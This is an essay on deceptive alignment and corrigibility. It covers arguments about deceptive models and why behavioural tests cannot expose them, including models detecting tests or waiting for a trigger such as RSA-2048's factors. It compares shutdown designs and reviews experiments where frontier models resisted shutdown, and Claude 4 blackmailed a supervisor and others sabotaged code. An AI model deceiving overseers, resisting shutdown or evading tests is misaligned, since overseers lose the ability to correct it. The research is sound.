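One argument is based on how many objectives fit the training data. A model that meets the three conditions for deception has a reason to learn the base objective, whatever its own objective is. It then scores well, so training puts little pressure on its objective to change. Far more objectives fit the data than are robustly aligned. In the Bible comparison, there is only one way to be Jesus and there are a few ways to be Luther, but anybody who fears hell can be Pascal. The objective that survives training is therefore probably a wrong one.

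Counting possibilities isn't very informative unless training is about equally likely to pick any of them, and it often isn't. In his own talk, Hubinger describes networks that learn to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape fit the data equally well, but the networks always learn to use colour.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a model would learn to point to the base objective too late. It can't do so until it has some idea of what that objective is, and by then it may already be able to deceive. Deceptive behaviour would score just as well, so building a pointer would do little to improve the score. The argument depends on the model acquiring a long-term goal and knowledge of its own situation early enough. A critic commenting on *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment* thought this unlikely, because an aligned model needs only to understand the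 base goal and point to it, while a deceptive one must also have the long-term goal and the knowledge of its situation before or at around the same time. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, adds that models go through an extremely long first stage of training, often on much of the internet. A model that understood its situation during this stage would expect much more supervised training, so it would need a very long-term goal to make pretending worthwhile.

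The order in which a model learns things also matters for internal alignment. Hubinger expects a model's goals and its knowledge of the world to improve together, with diminishing returns, so it would be odd for the goals to become perfect before the model had learned that it was in training. He therefore thinks internal alignment is unlikely for a complicated objective. Once the model understands the objective better than its own goals reflect it, training can improve the model's score by building a pointer to the objective or by making an existing goal long-term. Hubinger argues that making a goal long-term is the smaller change, because the model's own reasoning would then lead it to do what the trainers want, while a pointer needs a long series of small corrections.

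Selecting for less computing time favours internal alignment. An assistant with an internalised goal can start a task immediately, while one with a pointer first has to work out what users want. A deceptive assistant has to do that and also watch for chances to stop pretending. Hubinger sees some hope in this but doesn't expect it to be enough. The extra computation might be tiny compared with the work of a difficult task, and forcing a network to be as small as possible tends to make it perform badly on new data.

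A preference for shorter descriptions favours pointers and deception over internalised goals. A model with an internalised goal must store everything users want, while one with a pointer can store a short reference and look up the details. A deceptive model only needs some simple long-term goal. One commenter objected that a deceptive model must still be able to find the trainers' objective in its picture of the world. If it can, an aligned model could use the same reference as its goal, and might not need a longer description than the deceptive model.

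If training favours simple models so that each extra bit of description halves a model's chances, a robust pointer 10 bits longer than a deceptive goal would be about 1,000 times less likely. Hubinger thought a gap of 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome and a gap of 10,000 would be much worse, but didn't know which was closer to the truth.

The last argument is that a model might work out the base objective faster than training can change its goal, especially if it can keep notes from one task to the next. Catching it in a mistake might not help, because training could make it plan more carefully instead of giving it a better goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that trainers could react more strongly to a suspicious failure, for example by scrambling the model's parameters or calling in a human.

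In the 2022 talk, Hubinger concluded that training would produce deceptive models by default. But he assumed that training is demanding enough that a model must fully understand what the trainers want. Under this assumption, every mistaken pointer eventually lowers the score, so training removes non-robust pointers. Real training covers fewer situations, and the approval assistant could easily score well in all of them. The assumption also matters less for simple objectives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds the case for deception substantially weaker for models that only make predictions.

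None of the five arguments settles whether a pointer would be robust. If training favours short descriptions, it will favour the shortest pointer that fits the data, but nobody knows whether a neural network can represent "what Nora wants" more briefly than "what Nora would approve". Limits on computing time probably favour a pointer to approval, since predicting whether Nora will like the look of a folder is easier than checking whether her photos are safe.

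### Is this corrigibility at all?

When Soares and colleagues wrote about corrigibility in 2015, they wanted an agent that would let people change it or shut it down even if its goal was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues cite that paper but use the word for a model whose goal points to the base objective, which several researchers consider a different idea.

Koen Holtman, who works on agents with shutdown buttons, distinguishes "button-corrigibility" from "preference-learner-corrigibility". A button-corrigible agent lets people stop it or replace its goal by sending a special signal, and doesn't care whether they send it. A preference learner, like the robot in an assistance game, treats correction as evidence. The 2019 paper says that a corrigibly aligned model has to spend time learning about the base objective, and Holtman concluded that this must refer to preference learners. A button-corrigible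 agent that noticed people planning to press its button would have no reason to find out why, because it is indifferent to whether they press it.

Holtman wants an AI to have both properties because they protect against different dangers. A preference learner may learn the wrong thing, or learn the right thing in a terrible way, for example by discovering that people's preferences are much easier to model once everyone is addicted to an extreme drug. A working button would let people stop the AI.

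One reader of Hubinger's work on corrigibility liked the idea of pointing an AI at the right goal, because many good properties would then follow "for free". Another replied that this was just alignment, and that researchers had introduced the word corrigibility to contrast with it because the pointer is easy to get wrong. A later critic argued that the hope behind corrigibility was to be able to correct an AI after something had gone wrong with its goal. If the pointer is wrong, the AI also loses its reason to accept correction.

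The researcher Rohin Shah agrees that people use the word "corrigible" for different things but thinks preference learners are still relevant. Parents are far more capable than small children, yet they stop what they are doing if a child cries in pain, because the child knows something they don't. Shah argues that an AI could be much smarter than people and still accept many corrections for the same reason. The critic replied that parents are only updating their beliefs, and that they often overrule children when they think they know better. An AI that was very good at guessing people's interests might overrule them in the same way, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

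The critics are right that the approval assistant isn't corrigible by the 2015 standard. If Nora says "stop and copy the originals", the assistant has reason to obey while she is watching and to look for a faster way once she isn't. It would also have reason to avoid retraining that made it care about files nobody opens, unless she would approve of the retraining. It still counts as corrigibly aligned, because that term describes how a goal gets its content, while corrigibility in the older sense describes what an AI does when people try to change it.

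Usage still varies. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. This is much closer to the 2015 meaning. Hubinger has also said he is dissatisfied with existing definitions because they give researchers too little to check when they look inside a model.

### Why behavioural tests can't separate them

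Suppose the company wants to know which kind of assistant it has trained. Repeating the training tasks wouldn't help, because all four versions would copy the originals. The company could add a task in which the user doesn't open any files, and have an inspector open them later. This would expose the approval assistant, provided it didn't expect the inspection. But a deceptive assistant that suspected a test would copy the originals and pass. To distinguish an internalised goal from a robust pointer, the company would need a situation in which users wanted something that the built-in description didn't cover.

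*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general problem as a theorem. It assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to clues about whether they are being tested, and that two models with different goals behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tests cannot tell the two models apart, even if they are repeated. At every step of a test, both models have the same probability of giving any particular reply, so they have the same probability of producing any given test record and score.

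The theorem assumes most of what it proves, because it starts from two models that the tests don't distinguish. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit on what testers can conclude, and accepts that tests are useful for finding failures. Each new kind of test can rule out some goals, but a finite set of tests always leaves other goals that would also pass.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. The probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

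√(2I)

Here I is how much information the model's observations give it about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the difference is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the observations give it no such information, the model must behave the same on average in tests and outside them.

Testers could therefore try to make tests look exactly like ordinary use. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that testers could remove every difference. They would have to keep the AI away from any problem it couldn't have met in training, which would rule out much of what people want AI for. A deceptive model could also wait for a sign that its trainers couldn't fake. One suggested sign is the factors of RSA-2048, a number that is too hard to factor during training but that someone will probably factor eventually.

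Another approach is to give the model what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models get better at recognising such traps. Training a model after catching it might also just make it more cautious.

Hubinger therefore puts most hope in transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a model. They would have to show whether the assistant's choices depend on Nora's photos, her opinion of the folder, or the chance that somebody is about to retrain it. Finding a representation of what users want wouldn't be enough, since all four assistants could have one. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because a deceptive model can write whatever will reassure its readers.

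## Is it safer to point to instructions or to human control than to human values?

Training may give an AI a goal that points to something slightly different from what its trainers meant, and tests may not reveal the difference. If trainers can't rule out such errors, they could at least choose a target for which a small error does little damage. Researchers have proposed several targets that are narrower than the full range of human values. It is useful to compare them by what the AI does when someone orders a shutdown that it thinks is a mistake.

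### A shutdown order that looks like a mistake

Suppose Ines runs a seed bank, and an AI controls its freezers. She sees an alarm and orders the AI to shut down. The AI tells her that nobody else will be watching the freezers, and she repeats the order. The AI still thinks there is a 95% chance that she has misread the alarm, in which case shutting down will spoil seeds worth 20. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty, in which case carrying on will spoil seeds worth 100. The expected loss is 0.95 × 20 = 19 if it shuts down and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it carries on.

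An AI that aimed at idealised values would carry on, because a better-informed Ines would probably want the freezers to keep running. The best-known target of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's description of such a "sovereign" AI as one that would be safe to let run "without it accepting any human input trying to stop it". Carlsmith points out that by the usual argument from instrumental convergence, even an AI with perfect values would take over the world. The future might be good, but people would no longer control it.

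Christiano proposed a narrower target in 2017. An "act-based" agent considers what its overseer wants in the short term, which includes the agent accepting correction. This agent turns off because Ines wants it to. It doesn't need to treat her order as evidence about the freezers, and nobody has to balance its incentives. Christiano thinks an AI can be quite wrong about people and still predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky suggested that this prediction only seems easy to humans. Christiano replied that telling whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive should also be able to tell that its overseer would object.

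"Short-term preferences" is ambiguous, though. It could mean what Ines wants as she now understands things, or what she would want tonight if she had read the alarm correctly. On the second reading, the AI carries on, just as it would if it followed idealised values. One of Christiano's readers raised a problem with the first reading. People want to stay in control, but they may not notice when an argument from their AI has changed their mind in a way that reduces their control.

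Carlsmith prefers instructions as the target. His AI rejects any action that doesn't follow its instructions, even when obeying now means that it will follow no instructions later. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible would instead disobey Ines's one order to switch off so that it could follow the 200 she might give next month. Carlsmith's AI is like a person who won't tell a lie today even to prevent themselves from telling five tomorrow. It still needs to know which instruction to follow when two conflict, since Ines presumably also told it to keep the freezers cold.

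A fourth target is the person's power to correct the AI. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, calls this approach "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", or CAST. The AI shuts down because ignoring Ines would reduce her power over it. It might first leave her a note on how to restart it.

| Target | What the AI does when Ines repeats the order | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
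| What people would want on reflection | Carries on, if it is confident enough that she is mistaken | It may be confident and wrong, and nobody can stop it |
| What she wants in the short term | Shuts down, because she wants it to | It may substitute what she would want if she knew better |
| Her instructions | Shuts down, because she told it to | It may follow them in a way she failed to rule out |
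| Her power to correct it | Shuts down, because she would otherwise lose some of that power | It will also do harmful things if she insists |

If the AI is right about the alarm, all three narrower targets lead to a loss of 20 that the first target would avoid. People who favour the narrower targets accept such losses because the AI's 95% estimate may result from a fault.

### Does a roughly corrigible AI improve itself?

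A pointer to instructions or short-term preferences can still be wrong, but Christiano is optimistic mainly because the AI might help to correct it. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so they pass on a distorted goal. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the next version to know them better. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts out corrigible enough will become more so.

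Suppose the AI is wrong about what Ines wants in 20% of cases, and she asks it to help design its successor. If each generation checks the doubtful cases with her and this halves the error rate, the rate falls to about 0.6% after five generations. If each redesign also introduces new errors in 2% of cases, the rate settles near 4%. An AI that passed on its beliefs about what she wants without checking them, and introduced new errors at the same rate, would be wrong in 30% of cases after five generations.

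Christiano contrasts this with an AI that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. A slight difference in values could turn that AI and its overseer into adversaries. He thinks the same can happen in an assistance game if the values the AI infers differ slightly from those the person would reach on reflection. He considers such a difference quite likely because the AI's model of the person will inevitably contain errors.

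Evan Hubinger has described how a trained model might come to improve its own pointer. He thinks corrigible alignment, as his 2019 paper defined it, looks more like the fragile kind of corrigibility. Pointing only to short-term preferences would help if the first pointer was good enough and the model had a reason to improve it. Improving the pointer seems to require an agent that wants to change its own prior, which is odd because evidence normally changes an agent's beliefs but not its starting assumptions. Hubinger answers that an agent can trust someone else's assumptions more than its own. For example, the seed bank's AI might start out assuming that silence means consent. If it also had what Hubinger calls a "pre-prior", a belief that Ines is the better judge of what she wants, it would replace its assumption with hers. He expects training to favour pre-priors because they help agents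 correct their own biases.

This would have helped the household robot that refused to let an engineer remove its rule about silence. But training also has to get the pre-prior right, and a model might learn to trust Ines about silence but not about shutdown. Hubinger says it is unclear how anyone could verify that a model had this kind of corrigibility.

The strongest criticism concerns errors that nobody can see. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) compares AI developers to engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks. But the ship must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test produces those stresses. The engineers succeed only if they can use a theory of waves, salt and ageing to calculate how much stronger to make each part.

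Gillen lists flaws that could stay hidden until an AI has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. The AI might be guided by an imagined overseer whom it consults only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, so it would stop consulting the overseer as it learned more. Or it might have a desire that it has never considered because it had no way to fulfil it.

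Suppose an AI has 40 flaws that tests can reveal and five that appear only after it has redesigned itself. If each round of testing removes 90% of the remaining visible flaws, three rounds leave an average of 0.04 of them and all five of the others, so the AI looks almost perfect. Gillen adds that developers usually deal with bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may remove the cause or may just teach the AI to pass the test. A cooperative AI can't help much either, because it is also guessing about situations it has never been in.

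Gillen concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining possible designs and counting the faults that testing would miss, but admits that such a search may turn up many implausible faults. It is harder to dismiss the narrower point that Christiano's argument applies to errors that the AI or its overseer can notice. Christiano sets aside whether a learned predictor stays reliable in new situations, and he wrote in his original post that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against a predictor failing in this way.

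Harms, who had relied on the basin in his own proposal, has since accepted much of this criticism. He now also thinks the image confuses distance in behavior with distance in design. An AI may behave almost like a perfectly corrigible one, while the nearest perfectly corrigible AI has a completely different design, so small adjustments would never reach it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* questions the other half of Christiano's contrast, asking whether human values might have a basin too. Harms doubts it, because people with unusual preferences generally protect those preferences, even when doing so sets them against everyone else.

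### Making human control the only goal

In Potham and Harms's (2025) version of CAST for large general-purpose models, the AI's one overriding objective is to empower its principal to understand, guide and correct it. Most goals give an agent reasons to protect itself. With this goal, the AI keeps itself in working order because it is no use to the principal if it is broken, but a shutdown order immediately overrides this. It doesn't defend its goals, because it wants the principal to be able to change them, and it acquires resources only as the principal directs.

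Potham and Harms explain the idea with short stories, each marked as corrigible or not. In one marked corrigible, an AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because spoiled food can't be restored and the principal can always open the door again, and then tells the principal what it did. In another, marked not corrigible, the principal tells the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This counts as a failure because the AI is serving a purpose of its own, even if that purpose is kind.

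Harms wants corrigibility to be the only top-level goal because any second goal might give the AI a reason to resist change. An AI that is partly corrigible and partly ethical, with a crude grasp of ethics, has an ethical reason to stop people from altering its ethics. He has a similar worry about Christiano's act-based agent, whose corrigibility follows from its concern for what people want. Suppose that agent gives happiness slightly too much importance. Revealing the flaw would be corrigible, but fixing it might make people less happy, and it isn't clear which consideration the agent would put first.

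Gillen sees a remaining tension in CAST. When the AI and its principal design the next version together, the AI may have a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes. Harms's protection is to have the AI strictly prefer not to manipulate the principal, and that preference also has to survive training.

Harms tried to define the principal's power mathematically. Ordinary preference satisfaction wouldn't do, because an AI could satisfy someone while leaving them powerless. His idea was that people are powerful if what happens depends on what they want. Imagine drawing two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed range of values that a person might have. Let f(x, y) be the outcome when the person's real values are x but they act as someone with values y would. In simplified form, the AI tries to maximise the average of

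v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

Both parts measure how good the outcome is by the standard of v. In the first, the person acts on v, and in the second, they act on v′. If their actions don't affect the outcome, the two parts are equal and the person's power is zero.

More than a year later, Harms found that this formula rewards an AI for ruining the world. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a catastrophe −100 whichever drink they want.

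- An obedient AI serves whatever the person orders. When v and v′ are the same, the two parts cancel out. When they differ, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1. The average is 0.5.
- A destructive AI obeys if the order doesn't match the person's real values, and causes a catastrophe if it does. When v and v′ are the same, the parts again cancel out. When they differ, the first part is 1 and the second is −100, which makes 101. The average is 50.5.

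The formula therefore scores the destructive AI much higher than the obedient one. People's orders normally match what they want, so the destructive AI would nearly always cause the catastrophe. Deleting the part after the minus sign fixes the example, because the obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −49.5. But this change could give an AI with ambiguous orders a reason to gather power in case the person turned out to want it. Harms now recommends discarding the formula, except as a warning.

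The failure weakens the claim that corrigibility is a simple concept and therefore easy to train, because a careful attempt to write it down went badly wrong and nobody noticed for over a year. It doesn't refute the general idea, which never depended on this formula. Harms had also listed several conditions that CAST needs in order to work, including that ordinary training can get close to real corrigibility, that an AI which is close will then become fully corrigible, and that somebody trustworthy is in charge.

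### Is corrigibility at odds with pursuing goals?

Some of Harms's colleagues at MIRI think corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it runs against the kind of thinking that makes an AI capable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* collects their argument from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that solves hard problems has to find plans its programmers didn't foresee and get round obstacles. Safeguards are obstacles too, so an AI that thinks this way will also find ways round them. Developers could try to make an exception for moments when people want to correct the AI. Yudkowsky compares this to training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training might work in familiar tests, but that answer conflicts with everything else the system has learned about addition.

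Part of MIRI's confidence comes from years of failed attempts at the shutdown problem. Its researchers now wish they had called it the preference-learning problem. A shutdown button makes what the AI wants depend on one yes-or-no answer from a human, and they couldn't find a stable way for an AI to accept even that.

Harms agrees that a force pushes AIs away from corrigibility but doesn't know how strong it is. In 2024 he knew of no experiment that had demonstrated it, and he suggested looking for it in agents too weak to be dangerous. If the force exists, training an AI to be more competent should gradually make it less willing to switch off.

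Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts that AIs may end up with strange motives and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would produce a worthless future. He argues that safe instruction-following needs much less precision. An image classifier can recognise nearly all the cats it comes across without sharing the human concept of a cat exactly, even though researchers can construct pictures that fool it and no person. Suppose an AI has learned "schmonesty", which matched honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. Those cases could matter a great deal if the AI aimed to fill the future with schmonesty. But if schmonesty only restrains what the AI does, it needs to rule out only the dangerous lies that the AI actually gets a chance to tell.

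MIRI's argument still applies to an AI that has been told to achieve something difficult. Carlsmith concedes that people will want AIs that can, for example, make money over ten years, and that such an AI may find a harmful method nobody thought to forbid. It is also hard to decide how much weight to give the restraint. Suppose the seed bank's AI treats resisting a shutdown order as a loss of 50. Carrying on would save 19 − 5 = 14, which is less than 50, so it shuts down. If the collection were ten times as valuable, carrying on would save 140, and the AI would resist. An absolute ban avoids this, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown instructions that kind of priority. Carlsmith fears that an AI with absolute bans would become obsessed with tiny risks of breaking them. It might refuse to repair its own off switch because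 the repair might damage it.

Carlsmith limits his conclusion to AIs of intermediate ability, which people can also give fewer opportunities to go wrong by using external controls. He hopes these AIs could do enough safety research to change the situation before much more capable systems arrive. He shares MIRI's alarm at relying on the strange motives of AIs smarter than people. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how capable an AI can be while imperfect corrigibility still keeps it safe, and evidence from today's models bears more directly on Carlsmith's claim than on MIRI's.

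### Accepting shutdown without caring what people want

Other researchers have tried to design an AI that accepts shutdown whatever its goal is. These designs don't depend on the AI understanding Ines or agreeing with her order.

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, tries to make shutting down and carrying on equally valuable to the agent. It has to keep adjusting the value of shutdown to match the value of carrying on. Otherwise, if the seed bank's AI valued both at 10 and a pump failure then reduced the value of carrying on to 6, the AI would gain 4 if Ines switched it off, so it would have a reason to frighten her into doing so. With the adjustment, the AI has no reason to stop Ines from pressing the switch or to make her press it. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and as Carey's games showed, it may bypass the switch to gain a few spare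 parts.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a stranger failure, caused by an attempted repair that amounts to having the AI believe nobody can ever press the button. The AI could then plan to terrify Ines into pressing the button whenever something goes wrong. Since it believes she can't press it, it concludes that nothing will go wrong.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two futures in which they run for different lengths of time. This differs from indifference, which a small advantage to either option would turn into a preference. An extra pound a year wouldn't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between careers in law and music, and a small advantage to running longer likewise shouldn't lead the agent to resist shutdown. Thornley suggests training this by giving an agent less reward when it keeps choosing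 futures of the same length.

Thorstad calls this design's loss of performance a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a game that lasts two steps, or ten coins if it presses a button that extends the game to five steps. Ideally, the trained agent picks each length half the time, so it averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would always press the button and get ten. The researchers who built these agents compare each run with the best possible run of the same length, so by their measure the agent is perfectly useful, though they acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by useful. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and who forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

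Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to avoid this loss. It starts from the observation that an AI will go to some trouble to prevent corrections only if it has no easier way to avoid them. Hudson therefore gives the AI a free way to refuse any correction, and then rewards it for not using it. The new reward for taking an action a is

Q(a, refusing) + δ, if the AI accepts corrections
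Q(a, refusing), if it refuses them

Here Q(a, refusing) is how well the AI predicts its original goal would do if it took action a and refused all corrections, and δ is a small bonus. The AI considers only this immediate reward, which it receives as soon as it has chosen, before anything happens.

For example, the coffee robot has a 10% chance of being switched off and loses 0.01 if it disables the switch. Let δ be 0.05.

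| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and refuses shutdown | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Disables the switch and accepts shutdown | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down, and it would disable the switch if it couldn't refuse. Under the transformed goal, it leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown. It also has no reason to cause a shutdown, because the reward is the same whether or not one happens.

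Hudson proved that the method works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before a correction arrives. This assumes that the world responds to what the AI does and not to which goal it has. An extended version penalises building other AIs that aren't corrigible, but it assumes that someone can list the actions that would create them.

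The robot in the table prefers leaving the switch alone to disabling it by only 0.01, which is the penalty for disabling it. Without that penalty, it would value the two options equally, so Hudson recommends making sure that interference always carries at least a slight penalty. The AI could still block a shutdown by accident or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The method also doesn't help choose the original goal. The seed bank's AI would accept Ines's order, but its original goal would determine whether it first warned her about the freezers.

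### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, combines several of these targets. It describes values that Anthropic hopes Claude will hold as its own, but during the current period of AI development it gives higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may openly disagree with Anthropic and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not try to get its way by lying, sabotaging work, copying itself elsewhere, or resisting shutdown or retraining.

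Anthropic explains its reasons and hopes Claude will agree, but it wants Claude to accept shutdown even if Claude disagrees and is confident in its own judgement. This deliberately departs from the off-switch game, in which a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. In the seed bank, Claude could tell Ines that she had misread the alarm, but it would still let her shut Claude down.

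Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

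Both companies' approaches are closer to Carlsmith's restraints on action than to Harms's single goal. Harms would expect trouble from Anthropic's approach in particular, because a model with its own ethical values may want to protect them from retraining. Anthropic in effect answers this concern by giving priority to oversight, but that works only if training produces a model with that priority.

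### When the person in charge is the danger

An AI that accepts every correction will also accept bad ones. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander responds to the complaint that safety researchers can't be satisfied. If an AI fights attempts to change its values, they call it dangerous, and if it doesn't, they object that anyone who controls it can easily turn it evil. Alexander answers that researchers had been asking for almost a decade for AIs that don't fight back, so they didn't invent the demand to suit the latest experiment. That shows the researchers were consistent, but anyone who controls an AI that doesn't fight back can still easily turn it evil.

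Harms openly accepts that a purely corrigible AI would obey harmful orders. In his view, if its principal tells it to build a biological weapon, it should check repeatedly that they understand the consequences, and then build the weapon. In one of the stories that Potham and Harms use, an AI counts as not corrigible because it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They also call for technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. These limits would probably have to come from outside the AI, because it is hard to see how to build them into one whose only goal is its principal's control. Harmful requests from ordinary users are less of a problem, because the principal can instruct the AI to refuse them.

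Anthropic separates accepting shutdown from obeying orders. Claude can refuse to help with a weapon and then let someone switch it off without having done any harm. Accepting retraining is riskier, because a skilled thief could train Claude until it no longer refused. Even so, under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that it has been stolen, it should stop helping and become passive but still not resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic accepts this risk because a model that resisted retraining whenever it judged its controllers illegitimate might judge wrongly.

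Protection against a malicious principal therefore depends largely on who can become the principal. Hudson warns that a corrigible AI can be redirected from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves a few private interests, and suggests that regulation or oversight bodies decide who may send corrections. Harms imagines about five people, chosen by different governments, whose consensus counts as the principal's will. In a discussion of Christiano's post, a reader pointed out that an AI meant to enforce a treaty can't be corrigible to either side, since each could order it to overlook a breach. Christiano suggested making it answer to a court, and agreed that someone would still have to work out how to build one.

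## What do trained AI systems show?

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on systems ranging from simple agents in grid games to commercial language models. Most of the experiments measure whether a system stops when told to, but don't show why it stops. Its goal might point to what its user wants, training might have taught it to react to certain words, or it might be waiting for a better opportunity to resist. The clearest test of a system whose goal was designed to point to its user's goal was in the video game Minecraft, but that system had no off switch.

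### An assistant that infers what people are building

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues turned the assistance game into a building task in which only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of a house. Both can move around a small three-dimensional grid and place or break blocks. They both gain a point whenever either of them brings the building one step closer to the plan, and both lose a point whenever either takes it a step further away.

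The assistant's neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position in the grid when the house is finished. It also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant searches possible moves, using these estimates to score them. Suppose it is 80% sure that a wall should have a fifth row. Adding a block to that row is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the assistant adds several. The person breaks one of them, and the assistant's estimate falls to 10%. Breaking each of the others is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant removes them. People who played with the real assistant were impressed that it did this after they had broken only one or two blocks.

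PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, mostly failed at the same task. In 1,000 test games with a simulated person, the basic PPO assistant built none of the house. It had to learn two skills at once, guessing the plan and acting on its guesses, and early in training it mostly learned that placing blocks loses points. AssistanceZero, which learns the two skills separately, built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

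The best PPO assistant built about 7%, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own moves. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. The shared score doesn't create this incentive, because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it. The researchers did not report seeing an assistant obstruct anyone, but the example shows that a small change to the objective can give an assistant a reason to do so.

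Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by methods that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned to predict what people would do, and the other then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. These assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage and an important part of how companies train their assistants, because it was hard to apply to this game.

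Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

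These results depend on what the assistant assumes about people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated builders. Assistants did worst when their training partners built almost perfectly, and best when the partners combined recordings of five real players with some planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found something similar in their navigation task, where a robot that expected perfect behaviour had trouble inferring goals.

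This experiment tests a pointer only narrowly. The test houses were new to the assistant, so it had learned to infer plans rather than just memorise some. But everyone it helped wanted the house on the plan. If someone had decided halfway through to build a tower instead, the assistant's response to their moves might have shown whether it served the person or only guessed at plans. The experiment didn't measure deference, because players could only move, place or break a block, or do nothing, so nobody could tell the assistant to stop.

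### How often do language models resist shutdown?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested only shutdown behaviour in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave 13 leading language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

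Those models had no instructions about what to do if a shutdown interrupted their work. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions made clear that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

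Thorstad draws modest conclusions from this because it is a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. The results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair as long as the models are given the instruction. Without it, three models resisted nearly every time, and it is worrying that they were the most capable ones.

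Another experiment, from 2025, tested whether a model would try to stop people from ordering a shutdown in the first place. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it responded with blackmail. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that their earlier tests found misaligned behaviour in models from across the industry. They also describe newer cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These newer cases don't test how models respond to shutdown or whether a model has a goal that points to human goals, but they show models acting against what at least some of the people involved would have wanted.

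### A survival drive or an unfinished task?

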